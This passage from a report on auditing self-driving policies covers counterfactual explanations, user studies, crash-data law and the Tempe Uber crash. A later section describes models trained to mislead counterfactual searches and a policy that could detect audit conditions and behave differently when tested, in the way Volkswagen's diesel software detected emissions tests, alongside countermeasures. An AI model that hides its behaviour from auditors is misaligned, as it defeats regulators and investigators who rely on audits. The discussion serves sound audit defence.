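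For 46 of 47 such decisions, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the policy choose the action that one of the altered policies had taken before failing. Often a single experience was enough. This is partly because many decisions were close, with the values of the best two actions differing by only 0.009 on a typical step in the full task. The original policy also rarely reached these states, which lay on the paths of the altered policies.

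To test whether these decisions mattered, the researchers let an altered policy drive up to the decision and then handed control to the original one. The original policy reached the goal in three of nine valid cases, but failed in all nine when they removed the experiences that explained the decision. In the other six cases, the car was at most 0.8 seconds from leaving the road, too late for either choice to help. So an explanation can identify the exact cause of a decision even when that decision no longer affects the outcome.

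### Access, cost and other road users

To use any of these methods, the auditor needs a simulator or a training log as well as query access. The table shows what each requires and how it treats other road users.

| Work | What changes | What an outsider needs | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaacov and colleagues | Obstacles | Query access and a simulator | None, only fixed obstacles |
| Ghazal and colleagues | Input signals | A runnable model of the system | Part of the system or its inputs |
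| Hart and Knoll | One vehicle's acceleration | Query access and a simulator | One ignores its surroundings, the rest follow driving rules |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | Other vehicles' destinations and paths | Query access, a traffic model and the parts of the reward | Follow paths drawn from predictions |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | Recent actions | A simulator that can repeat the same conditions | Behave independently of the car |
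| Dong and colleagues | Doses or engine thrust | A simulator and the reward | None |
| Irfan and colleagues | Training experiences | The full training log and the initial table | One parked vehicle and one pedestrian |

A manufacturer could give a regulator query access without revealing how the policy works, but a training log reveals a great deal. The regulator would also have to trust that the log is complete. This method gives exact answers only when the policy is a table, so a log isn't enough for a neural network.

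The simulator must also produce inputs that the policy accepts. The policies in the four driving studies by Hart and Knoll, Gyevnar and colleagues, Gajcin and Dusparic, and Irfan and colleagues received positions, speeds or similar features. A policy that drives from camera images needs realistic images at every step of every rerun, and flaws in those images could change its decisions, just as flaws in edited photographs could.

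Other road users are harder to simulate. Suppose an auditor tests whether braking earlier, at 2 m/s², would have avoided a crash. A simulated car follows 15 m behind at the same initial speed. If it repeats its recorded motion without slowing, it hits the braking car after about 3.9 seconds. A real driver would almost certainly have braked, so the rerun would wrongly make earlier braking look unsafe. Simulated drivers that always react perfectly would make some unsafe actions look safe. Repeating the rerun with quick, slow and inattentive drivers would show whether the conclusion depends on how the other drivers react.

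A changed action that avoids the crash once may have done so by luck, so an auditor has to rerun it many times. To be 95% confident that it works at least 99% of the time in a given simulator, the auditor needs about 300 reruns without a crash. A search that compares many alternatives has to repeat this for each serious candidate. This is practical on simple tracks. In MetaDrive, 400 runs took Yaacov and colleagues roughly 7 to 15 minutes. Rendering several cameras in heavy traffic would take much longer.

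A rerun also weakens the claim that a change is minimal. When an auditor edits one input and queries the policy once, everything else stays the same. But if the auditor moves an obstacle by 20 cm and reruns the drive, the car takes a slightly different path, receives different inputs and makes different decisions from then on. The distance measure includes only the 20 cm, but the two drives may differ in hundreds of ways, any of which could have prevented the crash.

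An auditor can recover some of this precision by running the original and changed scenes with the same random numbers for each road user and finding the first step where the policy chooses a different action. The auditor can then edit the policy's input at that step to see what the policy responded to. To test whether the decision affected the outcome, the auditor can force the other action at that step in the original scene, then return control to the policy. If the crash still happens, the auditor can repeat the test at the next step where the decisions differ. This takes a few extra runs per step, far fewer than searching every combination of actions would require. However, it can miss cases where preventing the crash required changing two decisions together.

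## Studies of whether people predict a policy better

The tests so far compared explanations with the policy or with a simulator. An auditor also has to draw the right conclusion from an explanation, and only experiments with people can show how often that happens.

### Prediction as a measure

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a standard for language models that explain their own answers: an explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. In their test, the observer sees a question, the model's answer and a second, similar question. The observer predicts the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

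(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. The score ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models tested. But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong answer. The observers were themselves language models, as in the tests of FAX, so these figures don't show how well people would do.

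The subtraction matters because people can often use common sense to predict what a policy will do without any explanation. For example, most people would expect a car to brake when it closes fast on another vehicle. The choice of test questions also matters, because predictions based on an explanation can be accurate in some situations and inaccurate in others nearby, as with the 35 m threshold for the braking rule.

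People can also predict well for the wrong reasons. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people predicted what various algorithms would do. Those who fully understood the algorithm were right 97.5% of the time. But 8% of all participants were right at least 80% of the time with an idea of the algorithm that had little or nothing in common with the real one. An auditor should therefore ask people for their reasons as well as their predictions.

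Surveys of trust don't measure how well people predict a policy. In *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 participants believed that they would trust an autonomous vehicle more if it could explain its actions, but they could believe this whether or not the explanations were true.

### Spotting a flawed policy

*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), an early paper on counterfactuals for Atari games, aims to provide a tool for acceptance testing. This is close to auditing, since users decide whether a policy has learned to respond to the right things. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on 60 people without expertise in machine learning.

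The researchers trained two policies to play Space Invaders and removed the player's ship from one policy's input. Both policies scored about the same. Participants watched a video of each, then said which one was malfunctioning and which of four kinds of object was missing from its input. Next they studied 20 game states, each with a counterfactual, and answered the same two questions again. For half the participants, the counterfactuals were images from a generative network. For the other half, each counterfactual was the most similar recorded frame, out of 25 million, in which the policy had taken a different action.

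| Type of counterfactual | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Most similar recorded frame | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

The counterfactual pictures also helped people identify the fault. Nobody in that group named the hidden ship after watching the videos, but 60% did after seeing the counterfactuals. About 25% would have named it by guessing among four objects, so the videos had probably drawn attention to the wrong ones.

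Practice alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the other group had the same practice and did not improve. That group's fall from 19 to 14 may be chance (p = 0.14). One passage of the paper wrongly reports that this group did significantly better after the explanations. The recorded frames were entirely realistic, but they often differed from the original in many ways. Some had extra rows of aliens, and some showed the ship in a new position, which hid the fault people were looking for.

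Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, later ran the same two policies on pictures generated by this method. The policies chose the intended action only 17% to 18% of the time, in a game with six actions. Most of the explanations were therefore invalid, yet they helped people find the fault. They probably helped because the pictures for the flawed policy never changed the ship's position, and people can find a blind spot by noticing what never changes. The test may also understate how often the explanations are valid, because the policies take four successive frames as input but the method generates only one. Huber and colleagues copied that frame four times, which removes all motion from the scene.

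Participants in the Space Invaders study also knew that exactly one of the two policies was faulty. An auditor doesn't know this, and the study could not measure how often people would report a fault in a sound policy.

### Understanding strategies and predicting actions

Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help with more than blind spots. They trained three Pac-Man policies. One was rewarded with the game's normal score, in which blue ghosts are worth most, another for eating power pills, and the third for staying alive. For each policy, participants saw five game states with the actions the policy chose, then selected up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw counterfactuals made by Olson and colleagues' method, and a third saw counterfactuals from a new method, which trains a network to change, for example,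 a state where the policy goes left into one where it goes right.

The groups averaged 0.80, 1.18 and 1.65 points out of 3. The effect size for the new method against no counterfactuals was 0.48. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the person with counterfactuals scores higher is 48 percentage points greater than the chance that they score lower.

Some of that difference may come from who remained in the study. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and kept all 30 in the group without counterfactuals, but only 23 in the group that had the new method. Reasons for exclusion included never looking at the counterfactuals, which could not apply to the group that had none. Inattentive people may therefore have stayed in that group and lowered its score.

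In a second task, participants chose which of two policies should play for them if they wanted to score more points or survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual helped them choose. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. People tend to assume that a policy that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive one can earn more by eating blue ghosts. As with the networks that read chest X-rays, people need to know the domain as well as what the policy relies on to judge it.

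*RACCER* (2023), which introduced the search method behind RACCER-Rewind, reports an experiment that comes closer to the prediction standard. Its policies control an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid and tries to shoot a dragon. For each of two policies, participants studied ten states with counterfactuals, then predicted the action in ten new states without any explanation. The 63 people who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the 58 who had seen GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185). With the GANterfactual-RL group as the baseline, Mayne and colleagues' formula gives an 18% reduction in errors.

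In that grid, all of RACCER's counterfactuals produced the stated action, compared with 58% of the other method's. An improvement of five percentage points seems small for such a difference in validity. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show that either method is better than watching the policy alone. When participants chose which policy suited a given aim, they were right 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with the other method, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

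### Showing what the other action would have led to

The third kind of experiment changes the action instead of the input, as ACTER does. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) forced a highway policy to take its second-best action, let it drive on for a few steps, and showed the result as a red car moving away from the real one. Dong and colleagues note that this method requires a short list of possible actions, so it does not extend directly to steering angles.

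Amitai and colleagues trained three policies that put different weights on changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants watched four scenes per policy and judged which of two aims had more weight in the policy. One group saw only the scenes. The other groups also saw the alternative outcomes or bar charts of the policy's expected reward from each aim, or both. After exclusions, 115 people remained.

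| What participants saw | Share correct | Satisfaction, out of 7 | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 0.31 | 5.40 | not given |
| Alternative outcomes | 0.42 | 4.90 | 4.04 |
| Reward charts | 0.45 | 5.06 | 3.80 |
| Both | 0.64 | 5.29 | 4.03 |

The combination was significantly better than each of the other three conditions. But the paper reports no test of the alternative outcomes against the scenes alone, so the evidence that they help without the charts is weak. The paper also describes 0.42 and 0.45 as better than random. Guessing between two answers gives 0.50, so this would be true only if the questions had a third possible answer.

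In a second study, each of 49 people used all three kinds of explanation and got 40%, 48% and 63% of answers right. Participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have raised its score. The charts require a network with a separate output for each part of the reward, so an outsider could not add them to an existing policy.

The researchers had picked scenes in which the alternative action made a large difference to the expected reward. When they repeated the study with randomly sampled scenes, people given either explanation alone did no better than chance on the less informative scenes. A crash investigator can't choose the scenes, because the crash determines which decisions need explaining.

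### Finding the cause of one failure

Auditors more often have to find out why something went wrong once than compare policies. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues came closest to studying this task in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025). They trained each policy to make coffee in one fixed layout of a version of the game Crafter. They then removed, moved or blocked an object so that the policy failed or took a poor route.

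The 70 participants, who were not recruited for expertise in AI, each saw a video and four snapshots of every failure. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a generated picture of how the world should have looked for the policy to choose the right action. Participants named the cause by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

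| What the researchers changed | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

These are large gains, and people with the pictures took no longer to answer. But each policy had trained in only one layout, so a picture of the world it expected probably showed that layout. Participants may have spotted the difference between the picture and the snapshot without learning anything about the policy. They could not make the same comparison in traffic, which has no single original layout. Showing a third group a photograph of the original layout would test whether the explanation adds anything beyond that comparison.

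The hardest case was also the one most like a shortcut, because the policy had come to depend on an object that was not needed to make the coffee. When that object was removed, almost three quarters of the people who saw pictures still got the cause wrong.

### When people feel helped

In the highway study, people who saw only the alternative outcomes got far fewer answers right than those who also had the charts, but were as confident. The group with the fewest correct answers reported the highest satisfaction, though no difference in satisfaction or confidence was significant. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the alternative outcomes first and 53% ranked the combination last, even though the combination had produced the most correct answers.

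Satisfaction ratings can also understate how much an explanation helps. In the Pac-Man study, people understood the strategies better with the new counterfactuals but were no more satisfied than those who had none. Several complained about visual flaws in the pictures.

The Space Invaders study comes closest to showing that a plausible explanation can mislead people who feel helped by it. All 60 participants rated their explanations useful, including the 30 who did no better, and possibly worse, after seeing recorded frames. However, they did not rate their confidence in the answer. Singh and colleagues found that trust in the policy rose along with accuracy, even though they had deliberately made these policies brittle and had just shown four failures.

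Fluent text carries a similar risk. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a language model explained a policy from a decision tree that imitates it. These explanations, which are not counterfactual, helped people predict the policy's next actions. But the researchers observed that lay people struggled to notice invented facts in an explanation.

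### A test in a real car

*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study that tested wrong explanations in online driving simulations because testing them in traffic could have endangered participants. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of explanations in a real car, on a closed course with an experienced safety driver.

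The method, CW-Net, replaces the last layer of a planner with one that first assigns probabilities to named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and then scores possible paths from those probabilities alone. It does not produce counterfactuals. In simulation, replacing the layer hardly changed how the planner drove. The car's display showed the concepts while the planner was in control, and in three situations this corrected what the driver believed.

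In the first case, the car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from the parked vehicles, the probability of that explanation fell and the car set off again. In the second, the car braked beside a traffic cone while the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone and repeated the drive, and the car braked in the same place. Rerunning the changed scene with real objects ruled out the cone as a necessary cause without an image editor or simulator, but it did not reveal what the planner had mistaken for a vehicle.

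The third situation is the most instructive for an audit. The car always stopped for a cyclist, but the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began starting the tests at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car each time, so anyone judging the planner by the car's behaviour would have been wrongly reassured.

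Three situations with one driver are too few to tell how often the display helps, so Kenny and colleagues recreated them online for 120 people. Those who saw the CW-Net explanation rated their agreement with the driver's original mistaken belief at 3.37 on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw a generic explanation. This is a very large difference, at 1.58 standard deviations. But participants rated a belief that the researchers already knew was wrong, right after reading an explanation that pointed to a different cause. They did not have to find the cause themselves or predict what the car would do next.

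The concept names may also be misleading. On held-out data, CW-Net's precision was 23%, so when it reported a concept, the concept was usually absent according to the labels. The planner's choice does depend on the number labeled "approaching stopped vehicle", but that number may represent something else. Removing the cone was a better test of the cause than reading the concept name.

### From these participants to an auditor

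Apart from the safety driver, the participants in these experiments with policies were mostly students, members of the public and online workers. This follows from the purpose of counterfactuals, which Gajcin and Dusparic note are meant for laypeople, whereas most ways of explaining a policy are meant for developers and experts. Crash investigators and test engineers might gain more from counterfactuals because they know which differences matter in traffic, or less because they would already predict the policies better without help.

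The policies were also simple. In 2026 Gajcin and colleagues still described counterfactuals for reinforcement learning as confined to simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. A Pac-Man player can see the whole maze at once, but a few seconds of driving may involve several camera views, dozens of road users and a motion history that no single picture shows. Policies can also play well in ways that people find unintuitive. Olson and colleagues avoided asking people to predict actions even in Space Invaders, because people in earlier research had found such predictions difficult and had sometimes done worse than guessing.

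A more basic difference is that the participants could not query the policy, whereas an auditor often can. An auditor with query access does not need to guess whether the car would brake at 40 m, so a study should test whether the explanation leads the auditor to the right queries sooner. A fair test would compare auditors who have query access and counterfactuals with auditors who have only query access, giving both groups the same time and the same records.

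Such a study could mix driving policies that have planted faults with sound ones, so that it also measures false alarms. Each participant would investigate one recorded failure, name the cause in their own words, and predict the policy's decisions in new situations, including dangerous ones. The main obstacle is the number of specialists needed. Huber and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.7 standard deviations. Two groups would require 56 crash investigators, but far fewer might be enough if each worked on several cases, some with counterfactuals and some without, in random order.

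## Deployed vehicles: records, access and legal duties

A crash investigator who wants to test a policy with counterfactual queries needs the software that was driving the vehicle and a record of the input it received. Vehicle law largely determines who can obtain both, and as of October 2026 much of that law is new or not yet in force.

### What vehicles will have to record

In June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum voted on the same requirements under two treaties. Countries in a 1958 agreement will accept vehicles approved in any other member country without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China take part through a 1998 agreement, which does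 not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

Neither vote created immediate duties for manufacturers. The United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the 1958 agreement six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around the end of January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides how much of the text to put into its own law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

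The rules require manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, to submit their safety management to audits and to report on performance after sale. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that each vehicle must store safety-relevant data, which must be available for oversight. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the experts on data storage corrected the draft to require images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after an event that triggers recording.

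*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains that investigators can use recorded vehicle data to establish whether the system or a person was driving, whether the system followed its emergency procedure, and when it braked or signalled. The UN working party accepted that people could also use the data to settle liability, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, this was not the main purpose.

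A record that shows what a car did may not contain enough data to rerun its policy. The policy may have used radar, laser scans and a map as well as images, and it may have received the images before the recorder compressed them. The recording may also be too short if the policy responds to its own past actions. If such a policy starts braking ten seconds before a collision, a recording that starts three seconds later will show the car braking but not what triggered the braking.

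### Approval in the European Union

In the EU, a manufacturer needs type approval (official permission to sell a design) before it can sell fully automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval conditions for vehicles that operate on a fixed route, in a predefined area or in automated valet parking. An amendment of March 2026 removed the limit on how many valet-parking vehicles a manufacturer can have approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

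The manufacturer must describe the system's architecture and how the company tested it. The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, then carries out spot checks and can run its own tests of any performance requirement. After approval, the manufacturer reports on the system's safety in use. The regulation does not give these powers to outside researchers or injured people.

One of the requirements contains a counterfactual of its own. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

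v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

This form of the rule reproduces the regulation's table of minimum times. In it, v is the closing speed, β the assumed maximum deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts, and τ the time the brakes take to reach full strength. For a vehicle whose passengers are seated and belted, β is 6 m/s², ρ is 0.1 s and τ is 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the threshold is 0.67 s, or a gap of 3.3 m. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in.

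In effect, the rule compares the vehicle with an imaginary one that brakes promptly and hard. An authority can apply it without knowing why the policy acted, but this means a policy can pass for the wrong reason. If the policy brakes because of the other vehicle's brake lights, and every test vehicle has them on, the authority will see successful stops. It would have to repeat the test with the lights off to expose the shortcut.

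The EU AI Act of 2024 adds little that applies directly to vehicles. Article 2 exempts AI in products under vehicle type-approval law from most of the Act and leaves the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing future vehicle rules. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions in uses such as credit scoring, which includes the loan applicants Wachter and colleagues had in mind. That right does not extend to a car's decision to brake, so a pedestrian hit by an automated car cannot rely on it.

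### Investigation in Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. The government can demand information from that company, and withholding safety information or giving false information about safety can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. As of 2025, the government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

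In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect in June 2025, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, they must report a crash if the automated system was active within the preceding 30 seconds and the crash had a listed consequence, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* to continue collecting the reports for another three years.

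These reports can reveal patterns across a fleet, but their quality varies. NHTSA acknowledges that some companies had reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, or the reverse. A crash report also can't replace the policy's inputs. To get those, the agency would have to use its wider power to demand information about crashes and possible defects, which its *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) describes as broad.

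These provisions neither require nor rule out counterfactual explanations as evidence. A manufacturer could include counterfactual tests in the safety case it submits under the UN rules, and an authority could request them while investigating a defect. The format of such tests is still open to influence. UN experts are drafting advice on what evidence manufacturers should supply (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027 on guidance that may cover data capture and safety cases.

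### What investigators learned from the Tempe crash

In March 2018 an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate manufacturers, published its report in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

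Most of the account of the system's decisions came from its logs. It first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to recognise that she was crossing. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms.

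The logs looked as they did because Uber's engineers had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Video from inside the car showed that the operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety practices among the contributing factors.

Volvo and Uber each used simulation to test whether another system would have done better. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated its own emergency braking, which did not operate while Uber's system was driving. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated a later version of its software, which detected her 88 m away and began braking about four seconds before the original time of impact. Both simulations replaced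 the driving system, so neither tested how the original would have responded to a different input.

Investigators could have distinguished between several possible reasons for the failure by replaying the sensor data through the original software with Herzberg on a crosswalk, with the bicycle removed, or with her classification fixed as "bicycle" from the start. If the system had braked early with the classification fixed, the changes in classification would have been enough to explain the delay. If it had still driven on, investigators would have had to examine other parts of the system, such as how it predicted a bicycle's path.

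They could also have removed the one-second delay. The logged speeds put the car about 22 m away when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from about 17 m/s to about 8 m/s, if Herzberg had been in the same place. But the car would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, and querying the software cannot show where she would have been by then.

Counterfactual queries would probably have refined the NTSB's account of the Uber crash but not overturned it. Uber's system recorded its classifications and predicted paths, so investigators could already follow its failure step by step. Queries about the policy would not have uncovered the operator's phone use or Uber's weak supervision. They would matter more for a planner that turns camera images directly into a path, which may not keep comparable records of its intermediate steps. Investigators might otherwise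 have to rely on the planner's own written reasoning, which was a poor guide to the path in some of the models tested at KAIST.

### The dispute over access

Holding the classification constant in Uber's software requires access to a value inside the system. Investigators with only query access could alter the sensor data and hope that the classification did not change. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that auditors with only query access cannot examine a system's components separately and may miss failures that a search using gradients would find. They also argue that explanations obtained through queries alone are often unreliable.

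Casper and colleagues want auditors to have both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data, code and the developer's own test results. The Tempe report supports the case for outside-the-box access. Uber's design decisions explained why the system had no suitable prediction for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and investigators would have struggled to establish this explanation from outputs alone.

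Among the methods described earlier, DRIV-EX and CADET need access to a planner's internals. STACHE only needs to query the planner, but its exhaustive search is impractical for a camera-based planner.

Manufacturers have reasons to resist white-box access. A driving policy's weights may have cost a great deal to produce, and a competitor who obtained them could use them immediately. A criminal could use them to search privately for a sticker or projected image that makes a car brake. Query access reduces these risks but does not eliminate them, because outsiders can train a copy on the policy's outputs, much as Samadi and colleagues trained their "student" policies.

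Queries also have a scientific advantage, because they test the car's decision directly. The internal features that Gagvani and colleagues studied were a poor guide to braking, which is a reason to confirm any conclusion from white-box analysis with a query. But queries alone may not find the faults worth confirming.

Casper and colleagues answer the security objection by proposing ways for auditors to use the weights without being able to copy them. An auditor could work at the company's premises, or send instructions to a protected computer that runs gradient searches and returns only the results. A confidentiality agreement would add a legal penalty for leaks.

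*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) goes further by using a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. The company loads its model and the auditor loads the tests, but neither can read the other's material. The hardware then issues a signed statement of which model and tests produced the result. The researchers built a prototype and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a language model.

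This approach could help a regulator who fears that a company has supplied a policy for the audit that differs from the one in its vehicles. But the signed statement identifies only the software that ran in the protected environment. Investigators could link that software to a crash only if the car had recorded a matching fingerprint of its own software at the time. The prototype also ran a fixed set of tests, whereas a counterfactual search chooses each query based on the previous answers. If those answers are detailed, they could gradually reveal the model.

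### Models trained to mislead the search

An auditor with access to the true policy can still get a misleading account of it. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models on data about loan applicants and about violent crime in communities so that a counterfactual search would produce misleading results. An auditor checking such a model for discrimination might compare how far, on average, members of two groups have to change their data to get a better decision. The model appears fair if the averages are the same.

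The researchers trained each model to meet this test while giving one group a hidden advantage, and learned a small change to the data, δ, at the same time. A search that started from the unaltered data of someone in the favoured group found only a distant counterfactual, so the two groups looked alike. Adding δ to the same data before the search produced a much closer one. The advantage was as large as a factor of 20. The models remained accurate enough to pass as ordinary classifiers.

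The trick works because common search methods follow the slope of the objective and can get stuck in a local minimum. Suppose a car brakes for a cyclist 30 m ahead with probability 0.90. At 31 m the probability rises to 0.95, but at 32 m a fault drops it to 0.10. A search for a change that would stop the car from braking, starting at 30 m, moves away from the fault because braking becomes more likely at 31 m. It might instead return the result that the car would have driven on if it had been travelling 4 m/s slower. That result would be valid, but an auditor could easily conclude from it that the car brakes reliably for cyclists at about 30 m.

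The fault is less than 2 m from the recorded situation, so an exhaustive search like STACHE's that tried every half-metre would find it and defeat this kind of manipulation. For larger problems, Slack and colleagues suggest starting the search from randomly altered inputs, a precaution similar to Wachter and colleagues' random starting points.

These experiments involved single predictions from tabular data, so they do not establish that a manufacturer could do the same with a driving policy. Training a policy to drive well and also mislead a search might be much harder. But a policy with memory gives a dishonest developer more options, because it could behave differently when its history is unusually short or when the same scene arrives many times in a row, as it would during an audit.

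A company can also cheat by making a car behave differently during tests, without manipulating any explanation. Volkswagen's diesel software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only then. US regulators said in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. An automated car's policy could similarly detect a test from edited images, a fixed sequence of scenes or the absence of vibration. Auditors can guard against this by mixing edited scenes with unaltered road recordings and checking that the policy's outputs for the recordings match what the car did.

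Choosing queries cleverly gives an auditor limited protection against a company determined to manipulate the audit. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies auditors who estimate a property such as equal treatment of two groups. It proves that if the company's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing queries can do better than random sampling. Although the result concerns estimates across a population rather than the cause of one crash, it suggests that an auditor should choose some queries at random and keep them secret from the company until a trusted party holds the software.

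### Fixing the conditions before the first query

Two auditors can explain the same crash differently without either making a mistake, as the braking rule showed. They can avoid this only by settling several choices before they know the results.

Auditors first need the exact software that the vehicle was running. The EU regulation provides for a software identification number, but the manufacturer defines it, and it represents the software relevant to type approval, so it may not distinguish two sets of weights. A cryptographic hash would, because it is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. A manufacturer could deposit the hash of every release with a regulator without revealing the software itself. The hash should cover the policy, the code that prepares the sensor data and any rule-based safety system. In Kenny and colleagues' test car, a rule-based safety system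 stopped for the cyclist when the planner would not have.

The observation history has to include everything the policy used, in the form the policy received it. For a policy with internal memory, the auditor needs either every input since the memory was last empty or a copy of the memory at the start of the recording. Saving a copy every few seconds would usually take far less space than storing every input from the trip. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering standards body, defines a minimum set of data and a common format for crash records, and notes that the driving system could hold the only record of a collision. A common format makes records easier to compare, but the auditor still has to replay them to find out whether they are complete.

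The auditor should rerun the policy on the unedited record before trying any counterfactual. If the policy does not repeat its recorded action, something is missing, such as a sensor, a setting or the random seed. Without that check, the auditor might attribute a changed decision to an edit when the replay would have produced it without the edit.

If a policy samples its actions, an auditor who has the random seed can replay them exactly. Without the seed, the auditor can still compare how likely each action is. Suppose the policy brakes in 60 of 100 replays of the original record and 45 of 100 replays of the edited one. The difference is a little over two standard errors, so the edit probably had an effect. With only 20 replays of each, the same percentages would differ by less than one standard error. The audit plan should therefore also specify the number of replays.

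The plan must also define the decision and the distance measure. "Braked" might mean any pressure on the brakes or a deceleration above 2 m/s², and the choice can change which edit is smallest. The auditor should name the features the search may alter and the data set used for any scaling. An auditor who uses several distance measures should choose them in advance and publish all the results.

Finally, the auditor has to set a search budget, which is the number of queries, starting points and hours to use. Suppose a search from a random starting point has a 10% chance of finding a smaller edit than the best one so far. Then 20 independent starts still have a 12% chance of missing it, and getting that below 1% takes 44 starts. The chance per start is usually unknown, but auditors can estimate it with planted faults. If the report gives the budget and the number of failed searches, another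 auditor can repeat the work or continue from where it stopped.
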